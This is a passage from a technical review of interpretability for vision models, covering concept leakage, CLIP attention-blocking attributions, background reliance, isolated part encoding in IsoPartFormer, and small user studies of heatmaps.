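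On the shapes, the standard model had the worst possible leakage but responded to masking almost exactly as it should. CEM and ProbCBM, two later designs that represent each concept by a vector, had less leakage, which Raman and colleagues count as an advantage. But covering an unrelated shape changed these two models' scores nearly as much as covering the right one. This seems a more serious fault than leakage for anyone reading the scores as explanations.

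On CUB, covering the named part changed the standard model's scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. Most attributes are absent from any one bird, and a score near zero has little room to fall, which helps explain the low averages. The small gap between the two figures is stronger evidence that the model did not rely specifically on the named part. The black patches could cause some of the change, but the researchers report that filling them with a mean value confirmed the results. They attribute the small gap to models inferring one part's attributes from others, such as the colour of the tail from the body and head.

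Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced locality intervention. With half the available combinations in the training set, it fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. The CUB figure is hard to interpret because two birds with white throats can differ in lighting and pose, so the throats themselves may make their scores differ.

### Blocking groups of patches in CLIP

In a vision transformer, a tester can leave the pixels alone and prevent the model from reading certain patches. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, a paper presented at CVPR 2026, do this for CLIP with a method called CCI. It works in four steps:

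1. Sort the patch vectors into clusters of similar patches, seven in the paper's illustrations.
2. For one cluster at a time, set the attention to its patches to zero in every layer and head.
3. Compute the image vector again and record how far the similarity to the text falls.
4. Give every patch in the cluster a value proportional to that fall.

If s is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster k, the cluster's value is

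$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Blocking the cluster in every layer stops its information from reaching the image vector through other patches. The formula has a weakness when removing a cluster raises the similarity. For example, falls of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02 add up to only 0.02, so the formula gives values of 1.5, 0.5 and −1. Seven clusters are also coarse for testing parts, since a beak can easily end up in the same cluster as the rest of the head.

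On ImageNet, CCI did better than Grad-ECLIP on both deletion (an area of 0.181 versus 0.246) and insertion (0.418 versus 0.384). Agarwal and colleagues' figures for the older methods match those in Zhao and colleagues' earlier paper to three decimal places, so they may come from that paper. The comparison is fair only if both teams replaced deleted pixels in the same way.

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to find out how often the background causes CLIP's errors. For each wrong prediction, they drew the heatmap for the class CLIP had chosen and checked whether it overlapped more with the object or the background. They first looked at CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy and a hard set. The hard set is supposed to show animals against unusual backgrounds.

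CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set. The paper doesn't clearly label these figures as shares of errors, but some of its other figures make sense only if they are. Background errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, and this difference explains only about a tenth of the gap in accuracy between the two sets. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, caused far more errors than the background did.

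These figures probably understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, because they cover only wrong predictions. They leave out RW cases such as one of the paper's examples, in which CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

To vary the background more systematically, the researchers used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. They then changed the objects' size, viewpoint and position, which gave 396,000 images. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the background accounted for 15.6% of errors in the new settings (about 7% of all images) and 33.9% when the object was also small (about 25% of all images). CLIP seems to rely more on the background when objects are small, so it may do the same when the relevant part is as small as a beak.

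Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. Two models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset support this, as background errors made up 30.5% of errors on small objects with 16-pixel patches and 50.7% with 32-pixel patches. OpenAI's original models don't support it, because the version with 32-pixel patches had a slightly lower share of background errors in seven of the eight image groups. Its share was higher only for small objects.

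### Information that moves between patches

Blocking a patch in every layer is much stricter than ignoring it only at the end, because attention has mixed the patches by then. Suppose one entry of each patch vector represents "black", and it is 4 at the wing and 0 at the beak. In the next layer, attention adds 0.3 times the wing's vector to the beak's, so the beak's entry becomes 1.2. A classifier that ignores the wing patch and uses only the beak patch can still use the information that the wing is black.

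PF-CBM's fixed table can't prevent this, and the attention maps in *VIGOR* can't reveal it, because both deal with where the model reads information rather than where that information came from.

The effect matters more in medicine than in bird classification. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* also tested chest X-rays, again with a simple classifier for each part. For each finding, the researchers measured how often the part that predicted it best overlapped with the region radiologists had outlined. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays, the average was 53%. It rose to 62% when the parts could not exchange information inside the encoder. Even a slight overlap counted, and some findings had few images. The figures for pneumothorax are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a test set of ten images.

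The researchers then trained a model in two stages, the first to find the parts and the second to process each part alone. Overlap with the right region rose from 58% for a single-stage model to 76%. But the paper also reports that this training made the parts larger, and larger parts overlap with that region more easily.

Isolation also lowered the AUC for recognising the findings, from 87.6 to 81.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, when the model used only the isolated parts. Adding the predictions from the first stage raised it to 88.4, and the paper presents this as evidence that isolation improves performance while guaranteeing that the model uses the right parts of the image. That guarantee doesn't apply to the combined model, because the first stage uses features that already mix information from the whole image.

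### Encoding each part on its own

Tomczyk and colleagues tested classifiers that explain their predictions through parts by encoding each explained region without any other patches and measuring accuracy again. On CUB, PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 55.9%, and ProtoViT's from 82.5% to 0.7%. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input, so the researchers also retrained the last layers on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer's accuracy recovered to 85.1%, but ProtoViT's only to 15.4%.

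To measure the leakage itself, they compared the evidence $e_n$ credited to each part in the full image x with the evidence credited to it in $x_n$, where they had replaced everything else:

$$\text{cross-part influence}=\frac{\sum_n|e_n(x_n)-e_n(x)|}{\sum_n|e_n(x)|}$$

If a head and a wing have evidence of 4 and 1 in the full image but 3.5 and 1.2 alone, the changes add up to 0.7 out of a total of 5, so the influence is 14%. On CUB, the influence ranged from 8% to 52% for five existing classifiers, depending on the classifier and on what replaced the pixels.

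Their own model, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts without using part annotations and encodes each part separately. It also processes pairs of parts, but credits the result to the pair. The label score is the exact sum of these terms. The researchers measured faithfulness by how well a part's claimed contribution predicted the effect of removing the part:

| Version | Accuracy on CUB | Cross-part influence | Faithfulness |
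|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, full attention | 89.9% | 8.2% | 0.53 |
| Original encoder, isolated parts | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, full attention | 92.6% | 20.4% | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, isolated parts (final model) | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.90 |

The top two rows differ only in whether isolation was used, so they give the clearest estimate of its effect. Isolation removed all cross-part influence and raised faithfulness from 0.53 to 0.85, but lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. With fine-tuning, it again lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CUB, but by 3.2 points on a dataset of aircraft. Fine-tuning with full attention made the model more accurate but its explanations much worse, which would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

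The 0.0% follows from the design, since a part encoded alone can't respond to the others. The faithfulness score is more informative, though the design helps there too. The researchers also swapped one part of a bird for the same part of another species. On the fine-grained datasets, the swapped part's evidence favoured the new species in 57% to 80% of cases and the original in at most 0.5%, while the evidence from the other parts hardly changed.

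The model has two limitations for part-localisation tests. It sets the boundaries of each part using features from the whole image, so a part's shape could still carry some information about its surroundings. Its parts also have no names, so it gives a score for how much a region around the head contributed, but not for "red beak". With only six parts, the beak will often share a region with the rest of the head.

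### What heatmaps do for people

A faithful heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people photographs, each with two captions, and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Participants answered correctly 80.0% of the time with Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps and 67.6% of the time without them.

Each person judged five photographs in each condition, so the difference was 21 more correct answers out of 170. Some of the gain could come from practice, because everyone saw the heatmaps in the second half, when they had done the task for longer and seen more examples of CLIP's scores. The reported p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study is encouraging but doesn't establish that the heatmaps helped.

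Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot with 33 people, who saw explanations of bird classifications and had to pick the true species from four candidates. They also had to predict the model's decision:

| Explanation | True species, all trials | True species, model correct | Model's decision predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
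| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 99 trials per method, or three per person. If so, IsoPartFormer led Grad-CAM by three correct answers when people picked the true species. Its lead was larger when they predicted the model's decision, at 13 correct answers over Grad-CAM and five over ProtoViT, but the lead over ProtoViT could still easily be due to chance.

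With all four methods, people did worse over all trials than on the trials where the model was correct, so they must have done worse still when it was wrong. The explanations may have led them towards the model's mistake, or the birds that confused the model may have been hard for people too. Tomczyk and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that explanations can lead people to trust wrong predictions. In their own study, people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones with IsoPartFormer (2.95 against 2.32), but slightly more confident in their wrong answers with PDiscoFormer (2.54 against 2.40).

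Neither study separately tests the case that matters most for part localisation, where the model predicts the wrong label but the heatmap highlights a plausible part. A direct test would show people the same wrong predictions with no heatmap, a heatmap on the beak, or a heatmap on the background, and count how often they accept the label. If people accept more wrong labels when the heatmap is on the beak, mistakes could be harder to notice in a model with a good localisation score.
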